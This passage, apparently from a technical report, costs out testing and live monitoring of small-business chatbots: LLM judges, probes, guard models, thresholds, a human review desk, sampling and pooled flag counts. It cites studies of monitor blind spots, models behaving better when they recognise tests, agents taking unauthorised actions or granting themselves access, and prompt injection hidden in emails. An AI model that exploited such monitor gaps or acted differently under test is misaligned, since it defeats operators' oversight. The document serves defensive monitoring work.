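| Total | 177,000 | 24,500 | $0.77 | $7,705 |

Human review costs more than running the models. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of good replies, people would have to read about 5,000 false alarms. At three minutes each and $100 an hour, that would take 250 hours and cost $25,000. Running the test every month would cost about $39 per deployment per year, including $30 for reviewing false alarms. In the earlier example, operators who bore a fifth of the harm would pay at most $36, and only for a check as good as a four-hour review. Testing every three months would cost about $13 per deployment per year.

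To reduce the false alarms, Prefactor suggests using ordinary program rules wherever they are enough, such as a rule that looks for any number other than fourteen in a reply about returns. A second judge could also review every flagged reply before a person sees it.

How many faults the test finds depends mostly on the prompts. The pool's 200 faulty deployments each go wrong in one conversation in 200. Fifty prompts that resembled ordinary conversations would have a 22% chance of exposing a given fault (1 − 0.995⁵⁰), so they would expose about 44 of the 200. Prompts aimed at likely trouble spots, such as returns, prices and invented policies, should expose many more. A builder that repeats the test should write some new prompts each time, because the old ones will mostly find the same faults again.

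Tests with a simulated user can also be very cheap. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) puts the cost of simulating and grading 108 conversations, averaging fewer than four turns, at $0.17, compared with $1,080 for two human evaluators. The $0.17 excludes the cost of running the bot, and the comparison is fair only if the simulation finds the faults that people would.

Long audits are far more expensive. Meridian Labs gives no price for a full Petri run, but warns of "a few hours and a non-trivial API spend". The cost rises quickly with length because the auditor and the target both reread the conversation at every turn. If each turn adds 500 tokens, each model reads 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 232,500 tokens over 30 turns. With Sonnet as the auditor, Terra as the target and Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge, one conversation would cost about $1.50, and 170 of them about $250. Providers discount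 text they have just processed, and *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 90% discount for Opus 4.7. With that discount, the bill would fall to roughly $90 per deployment, or $900,000 for the pool. Ninety dollars is too much to spend on every shop's bot, but very little to spend on a template that thousands of shops use.

### When to test again

Test results go out of date whenever someone changes the deployment, but the builder rarely needs to repeat every test. An inventory shows which deployments a change affects.

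| Change | What to test |
| --- | --- |
| New version of the underlying model | The full set, on every deployment that uses the model |
| New instructions or files | Prompts about the changed subject, plus a short general set |
| New tool | Prompts that try to trigger the tool's most harmful action, on a copy where it can do no damage |
| A fault reported in another deployment | A few prompts aimed at that fault, on every deployment with the same template or model |

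To see whether a change made a deployment worse, the builder should run the same prompts with the same judge before and after the change. Gautam and colleagues treat a new judge, rule or set of scenarios as a new measuring instrument, whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. If the company behind the judge model withdraws it, the builder has to regrade the old replies with the replacement.

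Testing a shared template also tests the part of each deployment that was copied from it. In the earlier example, 120 shops inherited a leftover sentence about sixty-day returns from the "retail" template. The builder could have found it by testing the template before any shop had added its own policy. At that point, the only correct reply to a question about returns is that the bot doesn't know, so an answer of "sixty days" would reveal the error.

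The builder still has to test what each owner adds. Ten prompts about a shop's own instructions and files would cost about 15 cents per shop, or $1,500 for the pool. Results from Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that this testing is needed even for general safety, because testing GPT-4 alone would have missed 34 of the 382 custom GPTs that failed.

### What the tests miss

LLM judges can share blind spots with the models they grade. GPT-4o wrote the prompts for the 782 custom GPTs, graded the replies, and was one of the two OpenAI models used for comparison. If GPT-4o doesn't classify some kind of cheating as dishonest, it may neither write prompts that test for it nor mark down replies that contain it. Gautam and colleagues also list known biases in LLM judges, including a preference for longer answers and for a model's own writing. A judge from another company may help, but models trained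 on similar text can make similar mistakes, so people should grade some of the replies that passed as well as those that failed.

Some models also recognise tests and behave better during them. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added more realistic seeds and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. Together these led to a median drop of 47% in how often Claude models remarked that they were being tested. But the opportunities to misbehave became so inconspicuous that some models missed them.

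Tests are more convincing when they use material from real deployments. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave instructions, tool definitions and code from real deployments to Petri's auditor. Its conversations passed for real ones in 32.8% of comparisons, up from 4.6%, although the target models cheated about as often as before. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on that tests coding agents inside the software they normally run in. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts each test partway through a real coding session. A chatbot builder already has the instructions and files for every bot it hosts, so its tests can be more realistic than an outsider's.

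Testing for harmful behaviour can involve sending harmful requests, and Meridian Labs warns that providers may block accounts that send too many. A small shop that runs such a test on its own account could lose its bot, so the platform should run the test, with the provider's agreement.

The biggest gap in automated testing for small businesses is local facts, because a judge without the shop's real returns policy can't tell when an answer misstates it. The easiest remedy is an answer key. A language model drafts ten questions and answers from the shop's files, and the owner spends a few minutes correcting the answers. The builder can then reuse the key in every later test, as long as the owner keeps it up to date.

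## Live monitoring in stages on a fixed budget

An answer key covers only the questions somebody thought to write down. Customers ask others, so a bot that passes every test before release can still give a wrong answer, such as promising a customer sixty days. A monitor is a program or model that reads a deployment's real inputs and outputs and flags suspected faults. Careful monitors cost much more to run than crude ones, and human reviewers cost far more than either. A platform can therefore monitor in stages, with a cheap monitor reading all the traffic and passing only suspicious items to a more expensive one.

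### From fixed rules to a person

The costs below are assumptions for a conversation of 2,000 tokens.

| Stage | Takes in | Puts out | Cost per conversation | Who can run it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rules | Text, and any action the bot attempts | Match or no match | Almost nothing | Anyone with the logs |
| Probe | The model's internal activity | A score | Almost nothing | Whoever runs the model |
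| Small guard model | Text | "Safe" or "unsafe", often with a category | $0.00025 | Anyone with the logs |
| LLM judge | Text, a written rule, the shop's policy | A verdict with a reason | $0.008 | Anyone with the logs and access to a model |
| Person | The flagged conversation and the judge's reason | A decision | $5 | The owner or a review desk |

A fixed rule checks for a pattern, such as a card number in a reply or a command that deletes a database. It works well when the pattern is nearly always a problem, but badly on ordinary language, because "sixty days" could be part of the bot's false promise or the customer's question.

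A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token at each of its layers. The simplest probe multiplies one layer's numbers by learned weights and adds them up:

score = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of numbers, averaged over the text, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. A developer sets w and b by training on examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless. Running the probe takes almost no extra compute because the model has already computed x to answer. The bicycle shop can't use a probe because its model provider sends back only text, but the provider could run probes on the shop's behalf. The letting agency could in principle run a probe if it hosted an open-weight model itself, though it would need labelled examples and someone to train the probe.

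Guard models are small language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard are free to download and need no access to the monitored model's internals. Their categories cover harms such as violence and self-harm, so a misstated returns policy fits none of them. To catch that kind of error, the platform would have to replace the guard model with a small general-purpose model that is given the shop's policy.

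### What the stages cost together

If each stage passes on only part of what it receives, the average cost per item is

cost per item = c₁ + a₁c₂ + a₁a₂c₃

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the costs of checking one item at each stage, a₁ is the share that the first stage passes on, and a₂ is the share of those that the second passes on.

The example pool produces 3 million conversations a month, or 6 billion tokens. Suppose an LLM judge reads each conversation along with 500 tokens of instructions and shop policy, then writes a 50-token verdict. At the Claude Sonnet prices used for the automated tests, that costs $0.00825 per conversation. A small model at an assumed $0.10 per million tokens could read the same text first and pass 5% of the conversations to the judge.

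| | Small model | Judge | Total per month | Per deployment per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge reads everything | None | $24,750 | $24,750 | $30 |
| Small model passes on 5% | $750 | $1,240 | $1,990 | $2.40 |

The first stage cuts the computing bill by a factor of twelve, but human review costs more than computing with or without that stage. If a person reviews about one conversation in 920, at three minutes and $5 each, the pool pays $16,350 a month for review, out of a total of $18,340 for the staged system. Once the first stage is in place, a cheaper judge saves very little, but a more accurate one that sends people fewer false alarms can save thousands of dollars.

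Monitoring in stages lowers detection as well as cost, because a faulty conversation has to be flagged at every stage to reach a person. If the small model passes on 95% of the faulty conversations and the judge flags 95% of those, about 90% reach a person. The judge never sees what the small model clears, so a better judge can't recover those cases. False alarm rates also multiply, which helps the platform. If the small model passes on 5% of harmless conversations and the judge wrongly flags 2% of those, the combined false alarm rate is 0.1%. That 2% is harder to achieve than it sounds, because the harmless conversations that one model misjudges are likely to be awkward cases that another misjudges too.

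### Setting thresholds

Most monitors output a score, and the platform chooses the threshold above which an item goes to the next stage. Suppose the pool has $10,000 a month. The small model costs $750, and sending the top-scoring 5% to the judge costs another $1,240. The remaining $8,010 buys about 1,600 human reviews, so the judge's threshold should pass roughly the top 1.1% of the 150,000 conversations it reads. The platform then tests other splits on conversations it has already labelled, to see whether another $1,000 would find more faults if spent on 200 human reviews or on about 120,000 more readings by the judge.

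A platform that wants a firm limit on cost can rank the day's conversations by score and have people read the top 50. The quality of review then varies from day to day. On a quiet day the readers work through harmless chats, and on the day a bad template goes live, real faults are left in the queue because the readers stop at 50.

A platform can also meet a budget on average by choosing randomly between two threshold settings. If one setting costs $8,000 a month and a stricter one costs $12,000, applying each to a random half of the traffic costs $10,000. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient way to find the best settings to mix. It also shows that a platform that only wants the fewest errors, whatever the cost, doesn't need random mixing, because a single pair of thresholds does at least as well.

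A platform can use conformal prediction to guarantee a maximum false alarm rate. The platform scores 999 harmless conversations and flags a new one only if its score is higher than all of theirs. If the new conversation is harmless and comes from the same mix of conversations, each of the 1,000 is equally likely to have the top score, so the chance of a false alarm is at most one in 1,000. With 99,999 harmless conversations, flagging any new one that beats the hundredth-highest score gives the same 0.1% limit and depends less on any one unusual conversation.

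The same method limits missed faults. With nine known faulty conversations, flagging every conversation that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring one will miss, on average, no more than one in ten similar faults. A single threshold can guarantee either limit but not both, and the other error rate may be very high. A faulty shop has only 1.5 bad conversations a month, compared with 300 across the pool, so collecting nine from one shop would take half a year, even if somebody recognised every one.

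These guarantees depend on future traffic resembling the sample, and small samples give imprecise results. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, set thresholds for a 10% false alarm rate using 58 harmless transcripts from one of their two datasets. On the remaining harmless transcripts, the actual false alarm rates for six monitors run on two models ranged from 1.3% to 13%.

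### How well cheap first stages work

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash that ask for help with cyberattacks. In their cascade, the probe clears prompts with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and passes the rest to a language model. The work has informed probes that Google now runs when people use Gemini.

They combined false alarms and misses into a weighted error that counted false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. Flash, prompted to act as the monitor, had an error of 2.04%. The probe they selected for further tests had an error of 2.64% at less than a ten-thousandth of Flash's cost, and the cheaper model Flash-Lite had an error of 3.71%. They write that one of the probes outperforms all the language models, but in their results Flash has a lower error than every probe. Combining the selected probe with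 Flash gave a lower error than Flash alone for about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. The paper gives the share of prompts sent on to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another, so the saving is less certain than the general finding that a probe can handle most cases without Flash.

A simple averaging probe missed 99% of attacks buried in very long prompts, because the harmful part made up so little of the average. The selected probe, which looks for the most suspicious short stretch of text, missed 3% of these. It still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, compared with 14% for Flash. All these probes read only what the user sends, so they would not help with the bicycle shop's bot, where the problem is a wrong answer to an innocent question.

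In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tested a similar cascade with a much weaker first stage. They generated step-by-step records of coding agents, some of which took unauthorised actions such as copying passwords to an outside server. The first stage used 847 text-matching rules, which settled 74.2% of the steps, and GPT-4.1-mini judged the rest. This cut the cost of monitoring 1,000 steps from $0.30 to about $0.08.

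The saving came at a high price in accuracy, measured on 216 runs that the developers had kept separate:

| Monitor | Bad runs caught | False alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules alone | 86.1% | 77.8% |
| Rules, then the judge | 75.9% | 44.4% |
| Judge alone | 95.4% | 5.6% |

The cascade did worse than its second stage because the rules could raise an alarm by themselves. The judge could not overrule a rule that matched with high confidence, and it did not review bad steps that the rules had confidently cleared. Google's probe could safely flag or clear cases by itself because it was nearly as accurate as the model behind it. A crude first stage should only clear items or pass them on, and the platform should check a sample of the cleared items.

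Even the judge's 5.6% false alarm rate is unreliable. The same judge had a rate of 36.4% on a larger set of runs built from the incident templates that the developers had used to write the rules.

### Choosing a judge

*AutoMonitor-Bench* compares judges directly. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, gave 22 language models 1,505 examples of misbehaviour, each paired with a harmless response to the same kind of task, and measured two rates:

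miss rate = missed misbehaviour ÷ all misbehaviour

false alarm rate = harmless responses flagged ÷ all harmless responses

Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54). But some models were worse than others on both measures, so choosing carefully can reduce both kinds of error. Proprietary models generally offered the better balance.

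Instructing a monitor to quote evidence for its verdict also helped it catch open safety violations, but made it flag many more harmless responses. The instruction helped little with flattery and bias, which monitors often missed and which rarely show up in a single quotable sentence.

Training a small monitor on known faults gives it a narrow skill. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on insecure code, and its miss rate for that kind of code fell from 59% to zero, with 3% false alarms. But it missed 86% of code that cheated on a task. A chatbot builder could reasonably train a small monitor to spot invented policies, which are common and easy to describe, but shouldn't expect it to catch other faults.

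Pramod and colleagues compared detection with cost. Their 6,200 transcripts, generated by a language model, cover two ways of misusing an agent. In one, a user splits a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces. In the other, called prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in an email or web page that the agent reads. The table gives the share of harmful transcripts flagged at a false alarm rate of at most 10%. The first three monitors all use Gemma 4.

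| Monitor | Split-up jobs | Hidden instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge sees one reply at a time | 81% | 82% |
| Judge sees the whole conversation and rates its content | 98% | Could not stay within 10% |
| Judge sees the whole conversation and rates the agent's latest action | 95% | 99.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 83% | 49% |
| Qwen3Guard | 69% | 24% |

The judge that rated content failed on hidden instructions because the harmless transcripts also contained them, though in those the agent had read the instruction and ignored it. Rewording the prompt to ask about the agent's action solved most of the problem at no extra cost. Longer reasoning helped much less. Asking Gemma to reason step by step multiplied its output by 49 to 80 and slightly improved its ranking of harmful transcripts above harmless ones. With another model, Qwen3.6, the same request multiplied output by 38 to 113 and made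 the ranking slightly worse. In the pool, a sixtyfold increase would raise the judge's monthly bill for output from about $110 to $6,750.

A 10% false alarm rate is far too high for the pool because it would mean 300,000 false alarms a month. Pramod and colleagues chose such a loose limit because most of their monitors could meet it. At 2%, five of the six main combinations of Gemma monitor and attack type had no usable threshold, because the monitor gave the top score to more than 2% of harmless transcripts and no threshold can separate transcripts with the same score.

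### False alarms and the shared review desk

Suppose the pool's monitor catches 90% of faulty conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In a month, it flags 270 of the 300 faulty conversations and about 3,000 of the nearly 3 million harmless ones. Only one in twelve flagged conversations is faulty, because there are 10,000 harmless conversations for every faulty one.

The table keeps detection at 90% and changes only the false alarm rate. The last two columns assume that people read every alarm.

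| False alarm rate | False alarms a month | Share of alarms that are real | Reading time a month | Reading cost per deployment per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 300 | 47% | 29 hours | $3.40 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 8% | 164 hours | $20 |
| 1% | 30,000 | 0.9% | 1,514 hours | $182 |
| 5.6% (the *StepShield* judge) | 168,000 | 0.2% | 8,413 hours | $1,010 |

The same 5.6% false-alarm rate was tolerable in *StepShield*'s setting. Felicia and colleagues calculated that 60% of the judge's alarms would be real if 8.1% of runs were bad, as in their full test set. Faults are about 800 times rarer in the pool than in that test set.

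The pool's numbers, including the 0.1% figure, are still targets, because nobody seems to have published comparable results for wrong answers from small-business bots. The closest measured match is a probe that Kramár and colleagues developed with AlphaEvolve, a program that uses a language model to write and improve code. The probe flagged 0.1% of ordinary short prompts and missed 9.7% of short attacks, but it flagged 1.7% of harmless long prompts and missed 32% of attacks spread over several turns. It also had to detect only one well-defined danger.

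If the platform emails each alarm to the shop concerned, the average owner gets three or four false ones a year. For the 9,800 owners whose bots are sound, every alarm is false. An owner who doesn't know whether their bot is sound should still read each alarm, because it takes three minutes and has a one-in-twelve chance of revealing a fault that causes 18 failures a year. But owners will judge the monitor by the alarms they have already received, and by the third, most will delete the message unread. So will some of the 200 owners whose bots are faulty. At a 5.6% false alarm rate, each shop would get 17 false alarms a month, and ignoring them would be sensible.

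Alarms from every deployment go to a shared review desk. At 0.1%, there are about 3,270 a month, which is full-time work for one reviewer. The reviewer sees around nine real faults a day, enough to stay alert and learn what they look like. They can raise a threshold that produces useless alarms, and when the same leftover sentence appears in many shops, they can have the builder correct the template. If they can't tell whether an answer is wrong, they can ask the owner a short question ("Do you accept returns after sixty days?"), which is more likely to get a reply than an automated warning. Counting alarms per deployment also makes the work easier, since a faulty bot tends to set off several.

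The desk also needs the right to read flagged conversations and to pause a bot when its owner doesn't answer. It would read about one conversation in 920, which is much less intrusive than reading them all, but customers should still know about it. A tired reader can miss real faults, so the platform should mix in a few conversations known to be bad and count how many the reader catches.

Adding the desk to both machine stages brings the cost to about $22 per deployment per year. If the owner fixed a faulty bot as soon as it set off an alarm, the bot would fail 1.1 times on average instead of 18 times a year, which would prevent about 94% of a year's harm. An average operator in the pool bears a fifth of the losses and would save about $68 a year, so the desk would pay for itself even without counting the customers' share. At a 1% false alarm rate, it would cost around $184 and no operator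 would buy it voluntarily.

### Blocking, delaying and logging

A platform also has to decide what happens to a flagged reply.

| Response | What the customer gets | Cost of a false alarm | Suitable for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block | A standard message in place of the reply | A fair question goes unanswered | Harm that follows at once, such as a wrong medicine dose |
| Delay | The reply or action, after a person approves it or a set time passes | A late answer | Refunds, deletions, letters to tenants |
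| Log | The reply as usual, while the desk reads it later | A few minutes of the desk's time | Mistakes that someone can still correct |

Logging is enough for the bicycle shop's fault. If the bot tells a customer on Monday that she has sixty days to return a bicycle, and the desk reads the alarm on Tuesday, the shop can email her the correct policy while she still has 13 days left. Logging would not have helped at PocketOS, where the agent deleted the database in nine seconds.

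Blocking costs more than logging because the monitor has to check each reply before the customer sees it, usually along with everything said so far. To log a finished conversation of 2,000 tokens, a monitor reads it once. If the conversation consists of five exchanges of 400 tokens, blocking requires reading 400 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 6,000 tokens, three times as many. The customer also has to wait for each check. In *StepShield*, GPT-4.1-mini took about 0.3 seconds per step with the standard prompt and 0.9 seconds when it reasoned first.

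A monitor that blocks must also fire at the right moment, and one with a good detection rate can still have bad timing. When *StepShield*'s rules caught a bad run, only 23% of the alarms came at the first bad step or within three steps after it, about what random timing would achieve. Most came earlier, while the agent was still doing legitimate work. The judge's alarms fell within that window 89% of the time. Pramod and colleagues gave credit for a first flag that came after the agent's first harmful step but before it completed the harmful job. For split-up jobs, their best-timed Gemma monitor flagged 93% of harmful transcripts but got credit on only 50%, or 38% with a threshold fixed in advance. Nearly all the other flags were early.

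Early flags can be correct. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags and found that 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing email. A reviewer would probably want to see those, but an automatic block at that stage would also stop a security trainer writing an example for a class. Delaying or logging is therefore a better response to an early flag than blocking.

People who try to evade a staged monitor can often do so. Monitors are more dependable against accidental faults than against deliberate misuse.

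### Limits on permissions and spending

A limit on what a bot can do works whether the cause is an accident or an attack, and nobody has to detect anything. Suppose the bicycle shop lets its bot issue refunds. A monitor that catches 90% of wrong refunds still misses one in ten, and the one it misses could be for a $5,000 bicycle. If the payment system instead refuses any refund from the bot above $50, and stops at $200 a day, the most the shop can lose is

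maximum loss = daily limit × days until someone looks at the account

or $1,400 if the owner checks once a week. Larger refunds go to the owner for approval. If there are four a month at three minutes each, the limit costs $20 of the owner's time and needs no model, threshold or review desk.

Similar limits suit other small deployments. The letting agency's tool can have permission to write drafts but not send them. A coding agent can have an access key for the test system only. A monthly spending cap on the model provider account stops a bot stuck in a loop from running up a large bill overnight. These limits take minutes to set up, and a platform can make them the default for thousands of operators.

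The system itself has to enforce the limit. Felicia and colleagues also tested a monitor that watched for breaches of 23 kinds of constraint, such as writing files outside a permitted folder. It caught 24% of bad runs, raised false alarms on 25% of harmless ones, and missed every case in which an agent gave itself extra access rights. A monitor has to recognise a forbidden action from its description, but an access key that doesn't open the live database keeps the agent out however it describes what it is doing. Enforced limits also have gaps, because somebody has to think of each one in advance, and tight limits make a tool less useful.

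Permissions can't stop a bot from making false statements, but a builder can write some of its answers in advance. When a customer asks about returns, for example, the software can insert the shop's own paragraph instead of letting the model write one. The software has to recognise that the question is about returns, and the answer will sound stiff, but the inserted paragraph will always give the return period as fourteen days.

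## Sampling and pooling records across deployments

A month without alarms is weak evidence that a small bot is sound, because 300 conversations give a rare fault few chances to appear. If a fault shows in a share p of conversations, and each conversation is independent of the others, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is

chance of seeing the fault = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Each conversation looks fine with probability 1 − p, so all n look fine with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a faulty bot in the example pool, p is 1 in 200. A reader who never overlooked a mistake would have a 78% chance of finding the fault by reading all 300 of a month's conversations, and a 14% chance by reading 30.

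The same formula shows which fault rates a clean record can rule out. Statisticians usually rule out rates that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so a clean record rules out rates above roughly 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

| Conversations read | Chance of seeing a 1-in-200 fault | Fault rates that a clean record rules out |
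| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 14% | Above about 10% |
| 300 (one month) | 78% | Above about 1% |
| 600 (two months) | 95% | Above about 0.5% |
| 3,600 (one year) | Almost 100% | Above about 0.08% |

A faulty bot in the pool fails in 0.5% of conversations, so one month without a failure isn't enough to rule out the fault. Two months are barely enough, and the count has to start again whenever the bot changes. The formula also assumes that the fault could appear in any conversation, but a bot that misstates the Christmas opening hours could go eleven months without a failure.

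Reviewers can avoid most of the reading by selecting the conversations where a fault is likely to appear. Suppose 30 of the month's 300 conversations mention returns, and the false promise of sixty days appears only in those. Reading those 30 then finds the fault about as often as reading all 300. This method works only for faults that somebody has already thought of.

Knowing how other bots behave also helps. In the pool, 2% of bots are faulty. If reviewers checked everything for a month and made no mistakes, about 44 of the 200 faulty bots would still have a clean record, along with all 9,800 sound ones, so a bot with a clean month would have a 0.45% chance of being faulty. That is reassuring, but mostly because of the assumption that few bots are faulty in the first place. Mengesha and colleagues warn against treating sparse data as an absence of harm, which is an easy mistake to make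 with a small bot's logs.

### Dividing a fixed number of reviews

Suppose the chatbot builder can pay for human review of 1,000 of the pool's 3 million conversations a month, at $5 per review. The last two rows of the table use the monitor assumed for live monitoring, which catches 90% of faulty conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

| How the builder chooses 1,000 conversations | Faulty conversations found, on average |
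| --- | --- |
| At random | 0.1 |
| At random among deployments with five times the usual fault rate | 0.5 |
| At random among the monitor's flags | 83 |
| 900 from the flags and 100 at random | 74 |

Monitor scores are the best guide to where the faults are, but the builder should also consider how much harm a fault would do. A flagged record with a 5% chance of containing a wrong medicine dose deserves review before one with a 50% chance of containing a wrong closing time.

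The 100 random reviews can reveal problems that the monitor misses, although they almost never find any and reduce the total number of problems found by nine a month. Suppose a model update made the bots rude in one conversation in 50, and the monitor had no rule about rudeness. The number of flags wouldn't change, but 100 random reviews would have an 87% chance of including at least one rude conversation.

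Random reviews also make it possible to estimate the fault rate. The share of faults among all reviewed conversations is far too high, because reviewers mostly read suspicious ones. To correct for this, the builder divides each fault by the chance that its conversation had of being selected:

estimated number of faulty conversations = sum of 1/πᵢ over the faults found

Here πᵢ is the probability that conversation i is selected for review. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of 100,000 conversations. Reviewers read half of the flagged conversations and find 40 faulty ones. They also read 990 of the other 99,000, or one in 100, and find one faulty conversation. Weighting each faulty conversation by 1/πᵢ gives an estimate of 40 × 2 + 1 × 100 = 180, a rate of 0.18%. Without the weights, the estimated rate would be 41 / 1,490, or 2.8%, about fifteen times too high.

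More than half of the estimate depends on a single fault that reviewers found among the unflagged conversations. The estimate would have been 80 if they had found none and 280 if they had found two. Finding one fault in a one-in-100 sample is compatible with anything from about 3 to 560 missed faults. To narrow the range, the builder could have an LLM judge read a much larger random sample of unflagged conversations and have people check only what it flags. At $0.00825 each, 30,000 readings would cost about $250, compared with $150,000 for human readers. Faults that the judge also overlooks would still be missing from the estimate.

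The formula fails if some conversations have no chance of selection, because it then counts their faults as zero. The builder also has to record the selection chances when drawing the sample, since they can differ in ways nobody intended. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a paper on how Anthropic summarises Claude conversations, uses some samples drawn by picking the model's replies at random, which favours long conversations, and others drawn by picking whole conversations. Picking conversations at random across a platform favours busy bots in the same way. A chain of shops with 30,000 conversations a month would get a hundred times as many reviews as the bicycle shop.

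Reading a few conversations from every bot is a better way to find faulty bots, as opposed to faulty conversations, than reading many from a sample of bots. Suppose an LLM judge that made no mistakes could read 300,000 conversations. Reading 30 from every bot in the pool would expose about 28 of the 200 faulty ones. Reading all 300 from each of 1,000 randomly chosen bots would expose about 16, because a second bad conversation from the same bot adds little. However, 30 clean conversations are too few to show that a bot is not faulty.

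### Counting flags per deployment

Only one in twelve of the monitor's flags is real, but a faulty bot repeats its mistake, so its flags add up. In a month, a sound bot in the pool averages 0.3 false flags, while a faulty one averages 1.65 flags, mostly real. If the flags arrive independently, the builder can calculate how many bots will reach a given number of flags.

| The builder examines a bot after | Faulty bots picked out, of 200 | Sound bots picked out, of 9,800 | Share of these that are faulty |
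| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 flag in a month | 162 | 2,540 | 6% |
| 2 flags in a month | 98 | 362 | 21% |
| 3 flags in a month | 46 | 35 | 57% |
| 5 flags in three months | 110 | 23 | 83% |

Waiting for five flags in three months makes the builder's work much easier but delays action. By the end of the three months, an average faulty bot has misled four or five customers. For a bot that gives out medicine doses, the builder should act on the first flag.

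The table assumes that false alarms are spread evenly across safe bots, which is unlikely. Tamkin and colleagues grouped Anthropic's flagged conversations by subject and found that its safety classifiers had repeatedly flagged harmless requests for help with CVs and harmless conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. A recruitment agency's bot could therefore collect five flags in a week even if all its conversations were harmless. The builder should compare the bot's count with those of other recruitment bots, not with the bicycle shop's.

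### Learning from similar deployments

A bot with one flag in 40 conversations has a flag rate of 2.5%, but one flag more or fewer would make it 5% or zero. A hierarchical model steadies such estimates by using data from similar deployments, such as those with the same vendor, template or base model. It assumes that each bot has its own flag rate and that the rates within a family vary around an average. The family's data determine both the average and the amount of variation. In a common version for counts, the beta-binomial model, the estimate is

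estimated flag rate = (a + flags) ÷ (a + b + conversations)

The numbers *a* and *b* come from the family. They work as if the bot had started with a record of *a* flags in *a* + *b* conversations.

Suppose the bot uses a vendor's booking template, whose other copies average one flag in 200 conversations and vary enough to give a = 1 and b = 199. The bot's own record is one flag in 40 conversations, or 2.5%, so its estimate is (1 + 1) ÷ (200 + 40), or 0.83%. The bot's record gets a sixth of the weight, and the other copies get the rest. If the bot had ten flags in 400 conversations, also 2.5%, its record would get two thirds of the weight and the estimate would be 1.8%.

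If the template's copies averaged 3% instead (a = 6 and b = 194), one flag in 40 conversations would give an estimate of 2.9%, even though the bot's own behaviour is the same in both cases. This is unfair to a careful owner who happened to pick a bad template, so the estimate is a poor reason to suspend a bot, though it is a good way to choose which one to examine next.

Pooling can hide an odd deployment when the rest of the family is very uniform. Suppose the booking bots are so alike that a = 10 and b = 1,990, and one owner has added a price list full of errors. That owner's bot has three flags in 40 conversations, or 7.5%. The model estimates its flag rate at 13 ÷ 2,040, or 0.64%, barely above the family's average of 0.5%. The model attributes the three flags to chance because it assumes that the bot still resembles the others, which is no longer true with the new price list.

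To avoid this, the builder can check how surprising each bot's record is before averaging it with the others. At a flag rate of 0.5%, about one bot in 900 would get three or more flags in 40 conversations by chance. That is about eleven bots in 10,000, so three flags are a reason to look at a bot but don't prove a fault.

A different model may suit faults that are either present or absent. It treats every bot as either sound or faulty and calculates the chance that a given record came from a faulty one. With the example pool's numbers, one flag in 40 conversations raises that chance from 2% to 9%, and three flags raise it to 74%.

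The choice of family also matters. Together, the 120 shops with the faulty retail template would get about 198 flags a month, compared with 36 if they were all sound, too large a gap to mistake for chance. If the builder grouped bots only by base model, and they all used the same one, it would see 3,270 flags instead of 3,000. A slightly higher false alarm rate would produce the same total.

Pooling by template also makes reviewers more likely to find a shared fault. Reading five conversations from one of these shops would give them a 2.5% chance of finding the fault, while reading five from each of the 120 shops would give them a 95% chance.

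### Testing in groups

The economist Robert Dorfman proposed group testing in 1943 as a cheaper way to find syphilis among American army recruits. A laboratory mixes blood from k people and tests the mixture once. If the result is negative, all k people are clear. If it is positive, the laboratory tests each of them separately. When a share p of people are infected, the expected number of tests per person is

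1/k + 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The first term is each person's share of the group test. The rest is the chance that the group tests positive, in which case everyone in it needs another test. With p = 0.02 and k = 8, the total is 0.27 tests per person, so 10,000 people need about 2,700 tests.

Group testing saves less money on conversations than on blood samples, because a blood test costs the same however many people's blood is in the tube, while model providers charge by the token. Suppose 2% of conversations were faulty and an LLM judge checked them eight at a time, all from the same shop. One request would cost about $0.050, compared with $0.066 for eight separate ones. The builder would save only on the repeated instructions and verdicts, because the judge would still have to read all 16,000 tokens of conversation. After the judge had reread each conversation in the groups that failed, the average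 cost would be $0.0075 per conversation instead of $0.00825. Group testing would therefore cut the number of tests by 73% but the bill by only 9%. The judge might also overlook one bad reply in a long batch, much as healthy blood can dilute an infected sample.

Group testing saves far more when one test covers many copies of a template. Suppose the 10,000 deployments came from 500 templates with 20 copies each, and ten of the templates had a fault that all their copies inherited. The builder would test each template once and then test every copy of the ten that failed, 700 tests in all. At the 77 cents calculated for each automated test, that would cost $539, compared with about $7,700 for testing every deployment.

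The saving is so large because the 200 faulty deployments are concentrated in ten families. If they were scattered at random, a third of all groups of 20 would contain at least one faulty deployment, and the number of tests would rise from 700 to about 3,800. Each shop's own files would still need their short separate test.

### Summaries that hide individual conversations

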